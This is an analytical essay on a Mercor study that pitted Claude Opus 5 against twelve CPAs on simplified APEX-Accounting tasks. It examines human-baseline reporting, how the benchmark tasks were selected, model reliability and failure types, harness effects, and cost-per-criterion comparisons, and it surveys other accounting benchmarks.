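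Claude had no colleagues or knowledge of the company either, but that probably hurt the accountants more. A model can read dozens of unfamiliar files in minutes. An accountant reads more slowly, but one who knows the company can skip most of the files. In the full benchmark, even the company with the fewest files has 52 that matter to at least one task. Reading each for two minutes would take an hour and three-quarters, and some participants finished a task in about half an hour. If the simplified tasks kept most of the files, the fastest participants can't have read them all carefully.

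The hidden requirements also came from tasks that Mercor had designed to defeat models. Barton compares this to writing exam questions to challenge the top students, and says the requirements became hard to spot as the tasks evolved. One of the people who wrote the tasks defends the traps as realistic and says "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results." This opinion is informed, but it comes from somebody with a stake in the tasks, and the post reports no experiment that varied the conditions or the scoring. Even if each trap is realistic, the number of them may not be. A real company might have one unlogged batch in September without also having a misdated contract, a superseded price list and a cost in the wrong account.

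### What the task authors expected

The people who wrote the tasks expected low scores. They predicted 30% for a junior accountant and 55% for a mid-level one, and the 37% average falls between the two. If the twelve participants' scores varied by an ordinary amount, the 95% interval around that average would include 30% and stop just short of 55%.

If even a mid-level accountant should lose 45% of the marks, the low average reflects the difficulty of the tasks at least as much as any weakness in these twelve people. The predictions would be decent evidence if the authors made them before anyone saw the results, but the post doesn't state when they made them. People who already know that the average was 37% can easily believe that they expected something similar. The post also omits how many authors gave an estimate and how much they disagreed.

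The authors also knew where every trap was, which could have biased them in either direction. They may have thought a trap was obvious because they had set it, or overestimated its difficulty because they were proud of it.

### Experts who got almost everything right

Mercor's quality check makes the 37% harder to explain. As a final test of the full benchmark, Mercor gave 20 tasks to independent experts who had never seen them and who received only the request and the company's files. Benchek and colleagues report that the experts' answers matched the golden responses on 273 of 276 criteria (98.9%), with all three differences in a single task that had 19 criteria. The study's accountants averaged only about 37% on simplified versions of such tasks.

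The 20 tasks don't look unusually easy. They averaged 13.8 criteria each, almost the same as the whole benchmark, and Mercor ran the check after filtering the tasks to keep those on which models did badly. Like the accountants, the experts didn't know the companies and had to produce figures that depended on one another. So neither compounding errors nor an unfamiliar company is enough to explain the accountants' low average. Something else must have differed between the two groups, or in how Mercor judged their answers.

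One possible reason is experience. If the checkers came from the same pool as the benchmark's authors, they were probably about twice as experienced as the study's participants, but Benchek and colleagues describe them only as independent experts. The participants may also have spent much of their careers on audits or tax returns. The task authors evidently thought experience mattered a lot, since they expected mid-level accountants to beat juniors by 25 points. Another step of that size would put a senior at 80%, still well below 98.9%.

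Time could matter just as much. Barton's post gives the accounting tasks as an example of benchmark tasks that now take many experts tens of hours to build, and that one person couldn't complete without similar time and help. Most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, so if the checkers had a day or two for each task, that would explain much of the gap. But Benchek and colleagues don't say how long the checkers took, and a task usually takes longer to build than to solve.

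Comparing long attempts with short ones within the study wouldn't settle this, because people also take longer when they are struggling. Benchek and colleagues found the same problem with models. Under any given spending limit, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they spent more, probably because those tasks were harder. But scores went up when the researchers raised the limit.

The checkers may also have tried harder than the study participants. Careless answers would have made the quality check useless, so Mercor had a reason to choose careful checkers and pay them for thorough work. Participants might have seen four tedious tasks with nothing at stake. This is guesswork, because the post doesn't include the participants' pay and Benchek and colleagues don't report the checkers' pay.

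The 98.9% and 37% figures may also measure different things. The check was meant to find faulty tasks, so Mercor looked for places where an expert's answer disagreed with the golden response. If an expert doing the roaster's task left out the value of the remaining beans, the omission would fail a criterion in the study, but a reviewer looking for faulty tasks might ignore it because the expert hadn't contradicted anything. The reviewer might also excuse an arithmetic slip that the expert later admitted. Benchek and colleagues call the 1.1% of criteria on which the answers differed a defect rate, which fits this interpretation but doesn't prove it.

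The "simplified" tasks might also be harder to score well on. Participants had to deliver a table of results, while answers in the full benchmark include written findings. If Mercor cut the findings that were easy to get right and kept the figures that depended on one another, the same accountant could score lower on the shorter version.

It's less likely that the checkers simply relied on AI. The best model on the full benchmark met 56.4% of the criteria, so copying its answers would have produced far more than three disagreements.

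The evidence isn't good enough to tell whether experience, time, effort or the method of marking explains the low average, and several of them may have contributed. But the check does show that people can solve such tasks from the files. Barton illustrates the trend in benchmarking with a diagram that shows many tasks moving beyond what humans can do, and cites the accounting tasks as an example. This seems wrong for at least those 20 tasks, unless Barton means only that nobody could do them in an afternoon.

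### How the study compares with published standards

Most of these questions would be easy to answer if researchers reported human baselines in a standard way. In *Position*, Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, built on that work in a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help people misuse chemical or biological agents. The subject is a long way from bookkeeping, but the items on human baselines apply just as well to accountants:

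| Item | What a report should include | What the post includes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them | Twelve CPAs with about five and a half years' experience on average; nothing on recruitment |
| Sample size | Enough people for the comparison, ideally chosen with a power calculation | Twelve people; no calculation |
| Equal conditions | Any important differences between the human test and the AI test | The same four tasks; no comparison of tools or instructions |
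| Time and resources | Time allowed, time spent and what people could use | Time spent and access to the company's files, without AI; no time limit or list of other tools |
| Incentives | Pay, bonuses or other reasons to do well | Nothing |
| Results | Comparable statistics with a measure of uncertainty | Averages and ranges; no interval for the accountants' average |

The longer paper behind the post may fill some of these gaps.

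The post gives the number of participants and their qualifications, which is the minimum for sampling under McCaslin and colleagues' standard. Full credit also requires explaining how participants were recruited, because groups with similar credentials can score quite differently. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection of human benchmark scores includes two for experts on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Experts who had or were studying for PhDs in the relevant fields scored 81.2% in the test's original study, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. A difference of that size would have moved Mercor's accountants to roughly 25% or 49%, still far from Claude's score.

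Twelve accountants are enough to show that Claude did better, but too few to tell whether the group performed like the juniors or the mid-level accountants the task authors had in mind. The accountants' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, so Mercor would have needed about 100 accountants for an 80% chance of distinguishing an average of 37% from one of 30%.

The sample looks even smaller for the experiment Mercor originally planned, on how much AI helps accountants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury et al., 2026) recommends a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. With six people in each group, Mercor could have reliably detected a benefit at that threshold only if AI raised scores by more than 50 points. It would have needed fewer people if each accountant had done some tasks with AI and some without.

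It is harder to judge whether the accountants and models worked under equal conditions. They were given the same four tasks, but their instructions may have differed. In the spending experiments on the full benchmark, for example, Benchek and colleagues told models that an unfinished answer could earn partial credit. An accountant who didn't know this might leave a doubtful figure blank and lose a mark that a guess could have won. Kelly and colleagues also warn that people in a group without AI may use it anyway. The post doesn't say how Mercor prevented this, but cheating would probably have raised the accountants' average, so it is unlikely to explain the low score.

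The human score also depends on how researchers combine people's results. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives two adjusted human scores for the same competition on a very hard mathematics benchmark. The average team scored about 30%, but the score rises to 52% if a problem counts as solved when any team solved it. Mercor's 37% and Claude's 100% are both averages, so they fairly compare one accountant with one run of a model. If Mercor had counted every criterion that at least one of the twelve accountants met, the human score would have been higher, perhaps much higher, since the best attempts reached about 90%.

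The missing details about time and incentives are more serious, because they could change the average. McCaslin and colleagues say that any report should at least state the time allowed, and they warn that poor conditions or weak motivation can make a human baseline artificially low. In Mercor's study, that would exaggerate the models' lead. In their hypothetical example of a good report, participants get eight hours, $200 an hour and bonuses for high scores, and 14 of the 15 rate their own effort at eight out of ten or higher in a survey. Mercor could easily have run a similar survey, which would have given readers some idea of whether the accountants who scored near zero were stuck or had stopped trying.

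## Why do models that scored 100% here still fail much of the full benchmark?

Claude Opus 5 met every criterion in 20 attempts at the study tasks. In late September 2026, shortly before the study came out, its score on Mercor's leaderboard for the full benchmark was 54.5%, so it was missing almost half of the criteria on the kind of task Mercor had started from. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard with 61.8%.

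The best score rose by 15 points in under four months, from Claude Fable 5's 56.4% in July to 71.5% in mid-November, when Mercor ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first. Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 70.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. Each of these three scores has a margin of error of almost five points, so any of the three models could be the best.

Better models presumably account for much of that rise, but the test also changed, from 160 tasks to 100. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of another Mercor benchmark, in which experts audited the banking, consulting and law tasks three times and added missing information to the files. Scores rose overall, even though a stricter judge model now gives no credit for hedged answers. If Mercor revised the accounting tasks in the same way, some of the 15 points came from clearer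 tasks, and running Fable 5 on the 100 tasks would show how many.

### How Mercor chose the tasks

Mercor's experts wrote 599 candidate tasks, and frontier models scored high on them. Benchek and colleagues write that this left little room to tell the models apart, so they kept only the hardest material. They used scores from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For every company with at least 16 approved tasks, they averaged the scores on its 16 hardest, then built the benchmark from the ten companies with the lowest averages.

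A small example shows what this does to a score. Suppose a model does four tasks at each of four companies, and the designers want to keep the two hardest tasks from the two hardest companies:

| Company | Scores on its four tasks | Average | Average of its two hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee roaster | 100%, 100%, 60%, 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Bakery | 100%, 90%, 90%, 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Dentist | 100%, 100%, 80%, 60% | 85% | 70% |
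| Builder | 100%, 80%, 50%, 30% | 65% | 40% |

The model averages 80% over all 16 tasks. The designers keep only four, two from the builder and two from the roaster, and the model averages 50% on those. The lower score gives no new information about the model, because the designers have simply removed every job that it did perfectly. The businesses still need those jobs done every month, so the four remaining tasks are a poor guide to the monthly work of a small business.

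Benchek and colleagues don't report the models' average on all 599 candidates, so the real drop could be larger or smaller than 30 points. Mercor's company labels only go up to 14, which suggests it built not many more companies than it kept. In that case, most of the filtering happened within companies, and Mercor would have kept roughly the hardest 16 of the 40 tasks in each.

The law firm Sterling, Marsh ranked eleventh by difficulty. On average, models scored about six points higher on its ten published tasks than on the benchmark, and Opus 4.8 scored almost 14 points higher. The companies that Mercor rejected altogether would presumably be even easier.

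The filter may also have been unfair to particular models. A task can pass the filter because it is hard for every model or because it exploits a weakness of the three models used for filtering, which their successors may share. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which succeeded two of those models, still came first and third. That is a good argument that the filter didn't decide the ranking, though Fable 5 might have led by more without it. On the law firm's tasks, Fable 5 beat Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which had no predecessor in the filter, by more than 15 points, compared with 4 on the benchmark. But the law firm had only ten tasks, and Grok 4.5, which also had no predecessor in the filter, scored 10 points higher on them than on the benchmark.

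The way tasks were selected for the benchmark makes scores on the full benchmark lower than they would be on a more ordinary set of accounting tasks. But the study tasks also began as benchmark tasks, so selection can't explain why Opus 5 did so much better in the study.

### Reliability over eight runs

These are the results from July for five of the nine models:

| Model | Criteria met | Fully right in a single run | Fully right at least once in eight runs | Fully right in all eight |
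|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% |

The best figure in the last column, 2.6%, is about four tasks. Muse Spark 1.1 got about 34 tasks fully right at least once, but only about three of them every time. Five of the nine models got no task fully right every time.

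The models never fully solved 93 of the 160 tasks (58%). Different models solved different tasks among the other 67. Fable 5 solved 16 that Muse Spark 1.1 never did, and Muse Spark 1.1 solved 18 that Fable 5 never did. Together they solved about 50 tasks at least once, far more than either did alone, but a firm using both would have to pick the correct one out of 16 answers to each task, which might take longer than doing the work itself.

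Mercor hasn't stated new reliability figures in writing, but it gave a similar summary in late November, reporting that the best models now meet most of the criteria but still complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

Models have become much more consistent on Mercor's test of banking, consulting and law. Bennett and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra got 56.3% of those tasks right in all four of its runs. This figure can't replace the 2.6% for accounting, because the tasks are different and passing four runs is easier than passing eight. But it suggests that the July result no longer describes what frontier models can do in general.

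The same revision offers an explanation for why a model succeeds in one run and fails in the next. Some of the information needed was in the company's emails and messages. In some runs a model searched them and worked out what the company wanted, and in others it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 searched them in only about 15% of runs, even though they were told that files and messages might contain relevant context. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate was almost 30 percentage points higher. In the coffee roaster's case, a model that didn't search would miss the email about the 200 kg of beans that nobody logged.

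### What goes wrong

To find out why models failed the accounting tasks, Benchek and colleagues had an AI model sort 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models by category of failure. Accounting experts had helped develop the categories by reviewing runs that had gone badly.

| Type of failure | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 | 21 | 13 |
| Finding information | 3 | 2 | 5 |
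| Following instructions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Planning and self-correction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **28** | **22** |

Reasoning errors made up 79% of Fable 5's failures, 75% of GPT-5.6-Sol's and 59% of Muse Spark 1.1's. None of the 74 failures involved the use of tools. More surprisingly for an accounting test, none was an arithmetic error, although the researchers had a category for those. The models mostly had the right numbers and calculated correctly, but they used the numbers for the wrong thing.

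In one task, an organisation held $15,000 that a donor had restricted. It had to keep this money separate from money it could spend freely until it met the donor's conditions, which here required the donor's written authorisation. Fable 5 treated a program director's report as that authorisation and released the money, so the accounts would show it as available before the organisation had the right to spend it.

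Another task involved room-nights, the number of rooms a hotel has multiplied by the number of nights. The calculation called for a fixed total, but GPT-5.6-Sol subtracted the rooms that were out of order. For example, if a hotel with 100 rooms spreads $90,000 of costs over a 30-day month, the rate is $30 per room-night. Leaving out ten rooms that are closed all month raises the rate to $33.33 and makes every figure that uses it 11% too high. The model probably made this mistake because leaving out closed rooms makes sense in some calculations.

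In seven cases a model reached a correct result and later dropped or contradicted it. On some tasks, more than one model made the same mistake. For example, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both reported the floor area in a new tenant's lease as the total for the whole company.

These percentages are rough. With 22 to 28 failures per model, the gap between 79% and 59% could easily be due to chance. The researchers sampled runs with low scores, so runs that nearly passed might have failed for other reasons. Each run got only one label, although a failure can have several causes, as Muse Spark 1.1's did on the law firm's reconciliation. Experts checked that the failures were real, but the paper doesn't report how often they would have agreed with the AI model's labels.

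### A specialised harness made little difference

A better harness, the software around a model, should help if models fail because they can't find files or operate software, but it shouldn't help much if they fail at judgement. Benchek and colleagues tested this by running eight of the nine models in a second harness, which Mercor built with Ramp to resemble the one Ramp uses for its own accounting agents. This harness blocks a model from repeating an identical step, restricts it to the tools it needs and lets it hand parts of the search to subagents, which are separate copies that work in parallel and report back.

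The average score rose by only 1.2 points, or 0.3 without Grok 4.5, which gained 7.5. Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 both scored slightly lower. Fable 5 used subagents in 89% of its runs, almost five per task, with no measurable improvement.

This fits the failure analysis. It also makes it less likely that Opus 5 scored 100% in the study because it ran in a better harness. If Ramp's design moved most models by a point or two, a harness would have to be extraordinary to lift a model from 54.5% to 100%.

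The experiment provides less evidence about Ramp's claim that general-purpose models aren't enough for accounting because, as Kern and colleagues point out, the harness lacked the accounting skills, memory and controls that Ramp sells as part of Stack. Those could help with the kind of judgement that the models got wrong, for example by storing the rule that only the donor can release a restricted gift.

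### What simplifying the tasks may have removed

The most likely remaining explanation for the gap is the simplification, combined with the choice of which four tasks to simplify. Barton describes the study tasks as "medium-length, well-defined" but doesn't explain what Mercor changed.

Mercor must have removed or clarified the steps that were hardest for models, or picked tasks that Opus 5 could already do, because shortening the tasks would not have been enough to produce the 100% score. If every criterion in a benchmark task depends on the same ten steps, Opus 5's score of 54.5% means that it gets each step right about 94% of the time. Cutting the task to five equally difficult steps would have raised the score to 74%, and the chance of 20 perfect attempts in a row would have been about one in 400.

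The failure analysis suggests that those steps were decisions rather than searches. With the coffee roaster's insurance, for example, a model has to find the letter that contradicts the schedule and then decide that the letter is right. If the request includes the rule that letters from the insurer take priority, the model still has to find the letter but no longer has to decide which document is right. Searching accounts for only 10 of the best models' 74 failures, whereas an accountant with an hour and dozens of files can easily miss a letter.

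A change of this kind would help models more than people, which would fit Barton's description of the result. Barton concedes that the study tasks "happen to be" a test of what models do best, which is paying attention to detail, searching through files and following instructions closely. Without a list of the changes, this explanation is only a plausible guess. Mercor could settle the question by publishing one of the four tasks next to the original.

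The type of task may also have mattered slightly. Schedules and accruals were the hardest category for nearly every model in July, and Fable 5 met 51% of the criteria there, compared with 59% on reconciliations. If the study left out schedules and accruals, that would account for a few points of the difference.

### Should benchmarks measure work that no one person could do?

Barton thinks the trend towards tasks that one person couldn't do alone is reasonable. Cars made people more productive by moving them at 60 miles an hour, a speed nobody expects them to run. The best benchmarks should therefore measure work that used to be impossible or too expensive, rather than how well AI does the work people already do.

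Some benchmark designers outside Mercor are moving in this direction, and it seems to work in their fields. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a test in which an AI system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Models have rebuilt a program whose original version has about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to do this, but nobody has measured it. The result is still informative because a computer can check whether the new program produces the same output as the old one. Epoch also has a benchmark of mathematical problems that nobody had solved, each with a program that checks proposed solutions. Humans would score zero on it by design, but mathematicians would still want the answers.

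Accounting has no equivalent of that check. Somebody has to write the golden response, and if nobody can do the task, nobody can be sure the response is right. Mercor gets around this by planting the errors itself, which limits the test to errors its designers thought of. Barton has in mind work that AI would make newly possible. For example, a company could afford to compare every invoice with every contract each month, where its accountants now check a sample. The main value of such work would be in finding errors that nobody knew about.

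The comparison with cars has a weakness too. Speed is useful to almost any traveller, but a reconciliation doesn't become more valuable to a company because its author added traps until models failed. Even if Barton is right about where benchmarks should go, the APEX-Accounting tasks are a poor example of work that only AI can do, because experts solved a sample of them almost perfectly.

The obvious objection is that a test of this kind can't also serve as a comparison with ordinary human work, because even a human baseline that met every standard in *Position* would depend on the choice of tasks. Mercor's filter took out tasks on which models did well, which makes models look worse than they would in an accountant's normal month. But the simplification may also have taken out judgements that models get wrong, which would make them look better. Averaging the two scores would be a mistake,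 because these biases may not cancel.

Barton's argument also undermines the headline on the post. If the tasks really are beyond what one person can do, an average of 37% is poor evidence about junior accountants. The headline is justified if the tasks are a fair sample of a junior's work, but then Barton can't also use them to illustrate the trend.

Such benchmarks are still worth using. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of professional work, including Mercor's APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but conclude that high scores wouldn't mean AI can do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The study's tasks are too, perhaps even more than those in the full benchmark.

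Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's work on benchmarks, suggests in the podcast that a model that does well on a benchmark can do tasks like the ones in it, and that readers are responsible for any broader conclusion. Adamczewski replies that it's hard to say which tasks are similar enough. Mercor's results illustrate this difficulty. The study tasks came from the full benchmark and involved the same kind of monthly bookkeeping, but Opus 5 scored nearly twice as high on them as on the full benchmark. A company that wants to know whether a model can handle its accruals would learn more by giving it an old month's files, for which its accountants have already worked out the right answers.

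## How much cheaper is the AI?

On the study tasks, Claude Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each rubric criterion it met. The accountants cost $10.35 per criterion met, or 49 times as much, with their time valued at the median wage of US accountants.

Barton's page also describes the saving more vaguely, with frontier models "more than an order of magnitude" (ten times) cheaper in the text and "10x cheaper" in the summary line, which search engines can show under the title. Both are consistent with the chart's figure of 49 if ten is a minimum. They also refer to frontier models in general, some of which probably cost more to run than Opus 5. But a reader who sees only the search result gets a figure about a fifth of the chart's.

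### Why 49 is partly a measure of accuracy

The calculation divides the cost of the work by the number of criteria it met, so wrong answers raise the price just as slow work does. Spreading the accountants' cost over all the criteria they attempted, and not just the 37% they met, gives a lower figure:

$10.35 × 0.37 ≈ $3.83 per criterion attempted

$3.83 ÷ $0.21 ≈ 18

Claude met every criterion, so its cost is $0.21 with or without adjusting for accuracy. An accountant's attempt cost about 18 times as much as Claude's, and the accountants' lower accuracy multiplied that ratio by another 2.7. Both figures are approximate because they are calculated from averages. If the accountants did best on the tasks with the most criteria, they met more than 37% of all criteria, and the true ratio per attempt is above 18.

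If each task had ten criteria, an accountant's attempt would cost $38.30 and Claude's $2.10. The median wage for accountants and auditors was $83,680 a year, or $40.23 an hour, in 2025, the latest year with official figures, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. At that wage, $38.30 pays for 57 minutes of an accountant's work, and $2.10 pays for about three. An average of 57 minutes is plausible, since attempts mostly took between half an hour and three hours.

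Barton doesn't specify which year's wage the study used, but the year hardly matters, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a median of $39.27 an hour for May 2024. Seniority matters more, because a tenth of accountants earn $26.93 an hour or less and a tenth earn $69.27 or more. Using those wages instead of the median would change the 49 to about 33 or 85. Wages also leave out payroll taxes and benefits, and the price of running a model leaves out the work of connecting it to a company's files. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, recommends counting all these costs for both the accountant and the model.

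### The price of a correct answer

Dividing cost by success rate has a sound precedent in *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025), which defines the cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $2 and works half the time, a correct answer takes two attempts on average and so costs $4. This assumes that attempts are independent and that the buyer can recognise a correct answer.

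Neither assumption fits the accountants. An accountant who meets four of ten criteria for $38.30 won't meet the other six for another $57, and may well miss the same email on a second attempt. The roaster's owners also need the whole table to be right, and no accountant managed that, so the study gives no finite price for a correct human answer.

At the other extreme, Erol and colleagues assume that qualified experts are almost always right, so a correct answer from an expert costs the same as one attempt. That assumption would bring the ratio here back to 18. But accountants who got everything right might need much longer than 57 minutes. If one spent eight hours at $69.27 an hour, the task would cost $554, or 264 times Claude's $2.10.

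METR lists the cost of reaching a fixed score as one way to compare people with agents, and this method works even when the agent is better at every budget. Barton's figures don't provide that comparison because the two scores were so far apart. So although the figure of 49 fairly describes what happened in the study, it is a poor estimate of what a company would save on work of equal quality.

### Adding a person to check the work

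Most companies would want somebody to check Claude's table before it went into the books. Suppose the reviewer earns the median wage and the task again has ten criteria:

| Review time | Cost of review | Total with Claude | Claude's share of the total | Unreviewed accountant's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2.10 | 100% | 18 |
| 5 minutes | $3.35 | $5.45 | 39% | 7.0 |
| 15 minutes | $10.06 | $12.16 | 17% | 3.2 |
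| 30 minutes | $20.12 | $22.22 | 9% | 1.7 |
| 60 minutes | $40.23 | $42.33 | 5% | 0.9 |

Two or three minutes of review cost about as much as the model. With a 30-minute review, a model at half the price would save only $1.05 more, while a table that took five minutes less to check would save $3.35 more. Using the model no longer saves money once the review takes 54 minutes, or 31 minutes if the reviewer earns $69.27 an hour.

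The last column understates Claude's cost advantage because it includes review only for Claude, and the accountant's work needs checking too. If both get a 30-minute review, the totals are $58.42 for the accountant and $22.22 for Claude, a ratio of 2.6. Reviewing both lowers the ratio, but the company still saves $36.20 per task, the same as with no review.

OpenAI's researchers did a similar calculation with measured review times. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations. A task took an expert 404 minutes on average and cost $361, while assessing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5's output alone was 474 times cheaper than the expert's, or about $0.76 per task. But graders preferred it to the expert's work only 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever the model's version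 isn't good enough, the expected cost is:

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

This reduces the advantage from 474 times to 1.18. Trying the model repeatedly until it produces something acceptable raises it to 1.63.

GPT-5 is an old model, and experts would have to redo less of a better one's work. But even a free model that was always right would be only 4.2 times cheaper than the expert if the expert's review still cost $86. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the cost of reviewing human work, which makes the models look worse, and the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes them look better. Expert graders judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic.

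Reviewing the study tasks might take a smaller or larger share of the working time than it did there. Checking a sum is quick, but noticing that the table ignores an email about 200 kg of beans means searching the files again, which is most of the original job. The reviewer also needs enough skill, because on these tasks someone no better than the average participant could easily replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

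### When mistakes are expensive

Suppose a 30-minute review costs $20 and catches half of all wrong answers. The review pays for itself when the chance of a wrong answer, multiplied by what a wrong answer costs, exceeds $40. If a wrong answer costs $1,000, that means whenever the model is wrong more than 4% of the time.

Claude's 20 perfect attempts don't rule out a failure rate of 17%, and at that rate the review would be worthwhile wherever a mistake would cost more than about $240. The study therefore justifies skipping the review only where mistakes cost less than that. The case for review is stronger on harder work. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model passed 69% of audit tasks on a single attempt, and concluded that experts still have to check the results.

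The accountants made more mistakes than Claude on the study tasks, so a higher cost per mistake widens Claude's lead. It also makes the last few points of accuracy unusually valuable. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. At 45%, someone still has to check the work and often redo it. A company that knew a model was always right could stop paying for review, which by then is most of the cost.

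### What the full benchmark costs

Claude's $0.21 cost applies only to the study tasks. On the full benchmark, cost depends heavily on the model and the spending limit. Benchek and colleagues ran five models on the same tasks with limits of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. They converted each limit into tokens at the model's own prices, assuming 90% of tokens were input. The $1 limit allowed about 71,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5 and about 645,000 for the much cheaper Muse Spark 1.1.

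| Spending limit per task | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 11.8% | 47.2% |
| $5 | about 42% | about 51% |
| $10 | about 49% | about 52% |
| $50 | 55.2% | about 52% |
| Average spent at the $50 limit | $32.36 | $5.25 |

With a $1 budget, Fable 5 scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks, presumably because it often ran out of tokens before it had read enough. Muse Spark 1.1 achieved most of its best score with that budget. The other three models gained between 3 and 12 points over the whole range of budgets, and Grok 4.5's gain of 3 could be due to chance.

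Benchek and colleagues write that models used 64.7% of the $50 budget on average. That seems to be Fable 5's figure alone, since its $32.36 is 64.7% of $50 and Muse Spark 1.1 used barely a tenth of the budget.

At the benchmark's average of 13.7 criteria per task, Fable 5 cost about $4.30 per criterion met and Muse Spark 1.1 about $0.74. Fable 5's figure is 20 times what Opus 5 cost in the study. A company that switched from Muse Spark 1.1 to Fable 5 would pay $27 more per task to meet less than half a criterion more, or roughly $60 for each additional criterion. That might be worth it if the extra criterion covered the law firm's missing $23,500, but not if it covered a restated balance. Price is still not a reliable guide to quality among newer models. In late November, Mercor reported that the most expensive model on its leaderboard scored no better than models that cost far less per run.

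### Why expensive runs can score lower

That models scored higher under higher limits, but lower on the tasks where they spent more, is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group runs opposite to the trend across groups. Made-up figures for two of the coffee roaster's tasks show how it can happen:

| Spending limit | Cash reconciliation (easy) | Cost of beans (hard) |
|---|---|---|
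| $5 | Spends $1.00, scores 90% | Spends $4.00, scores 40% |
| $10 | Spends $1.50, scores 95% | Spends $9.00, scores 60% |

Each column shows that the same task scores higher when the model spends more. Within a row, the task with the higher spending has the lower score because it is harder. An owner who looked only at the first row might cut the spending limit, thinking that spending more makes the answers worse, and that would lower both scores.

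With a $5 limit, each extra dollar Fable 5 spent on a task was associated with a score about 10 percentage points lower. With a $10 limit the drop was 6 points, and at $50 there was no clear relationship. Benchek and colleagues note that their experiment can't confirm that difficulty is the cause. The limits may have contributed, since the most expensive runs under a tight limit include those that ran out of money before the model finished. That would help explain why the pattern fades at $50, which constrained at most 17% of any model's runs.

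### Cheap or not possible

The same pattern may explain both the AI's very low cost in the study and its poor results on the full benchmark. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that current agents usually either can do a task for less than a person would charge or can't do it at all. Cunningham, who works at METR, presents this as a broad tendency, and the evidence is still thin. METR later gave six models, all older than Opus 5, up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people became the better value once the budget passed a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model.

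If Cunningham is right, a model will be much cheaper than a person at almost any task it can do perfectly, and exactly how much cheaper matters less than the share of a company's work made up of such tasks. For example, if the coffee roaster pays $3,000 a month for its close and a model could take over 30% of that work without review, the roaster would save $850 a month with a model 18 times cheaper and $882 with one 49 times cheaper.

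## Do other tests of accounting work agree?

The coffee roaster could hand more of its monthly close to a model if models do well outside Mercor's four tasks. In other recent tests of accounting, audit and tax work, the best model score on each test ranges from about 11% to 97%. Most of that spread comes from how much a model has to work out for itself and how many mistakes the graders allow. Few of the tests include human scores.

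### From exam questions to a year of bookkeeping

OpenAI's GPT-4 passed accounting certification exams in 2023, and newer models get very few exam questions wrong. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models on the 2026 editions of six Japanese finance exams, all held after the models' reported training cutoffs. The first stage of Japan's national CPA exam has 93 multiple-choice questions on accounting, auditing and company law. Without tools, Claude Fable 5 scored 97.1% on it and GPT-6 Astra 96.8%, so each missed about three questions.

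The exam for tax accountants, which requires essays and long calculations, was harder. Fable 5 had the best score, 79.4%. Across the six exams, most of the models' errors came from missing knowledge, and calculation errors were rare. Every model did better when it could search the web.

An exam question contains the facts a candidate needs, and the candidate doesn't have to notice that a letter in another folder contradicts them. That may be why GPT-4 could pass exams in 2023 while GPT-4o, a later model, scored close to zero on the tasks in Mercor's study.

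In 2025 Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, ran a test much closer to the job. For AccountingBench, it had the models close the books each month using a year of financial records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those that CPAs had calculated, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Later in the year the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

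The models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, then struggled to correct the resulting errors. Suppose a café pays a $2,000 invoice from its coffee roaster in January, and the model records the payment as a new sale. January's profit is $2,000 too high, and the books still show the $2,000 as owed at the start of February. If the model tries to explain the unpaid invoice in February without finding the original mistake, it can easily make another.

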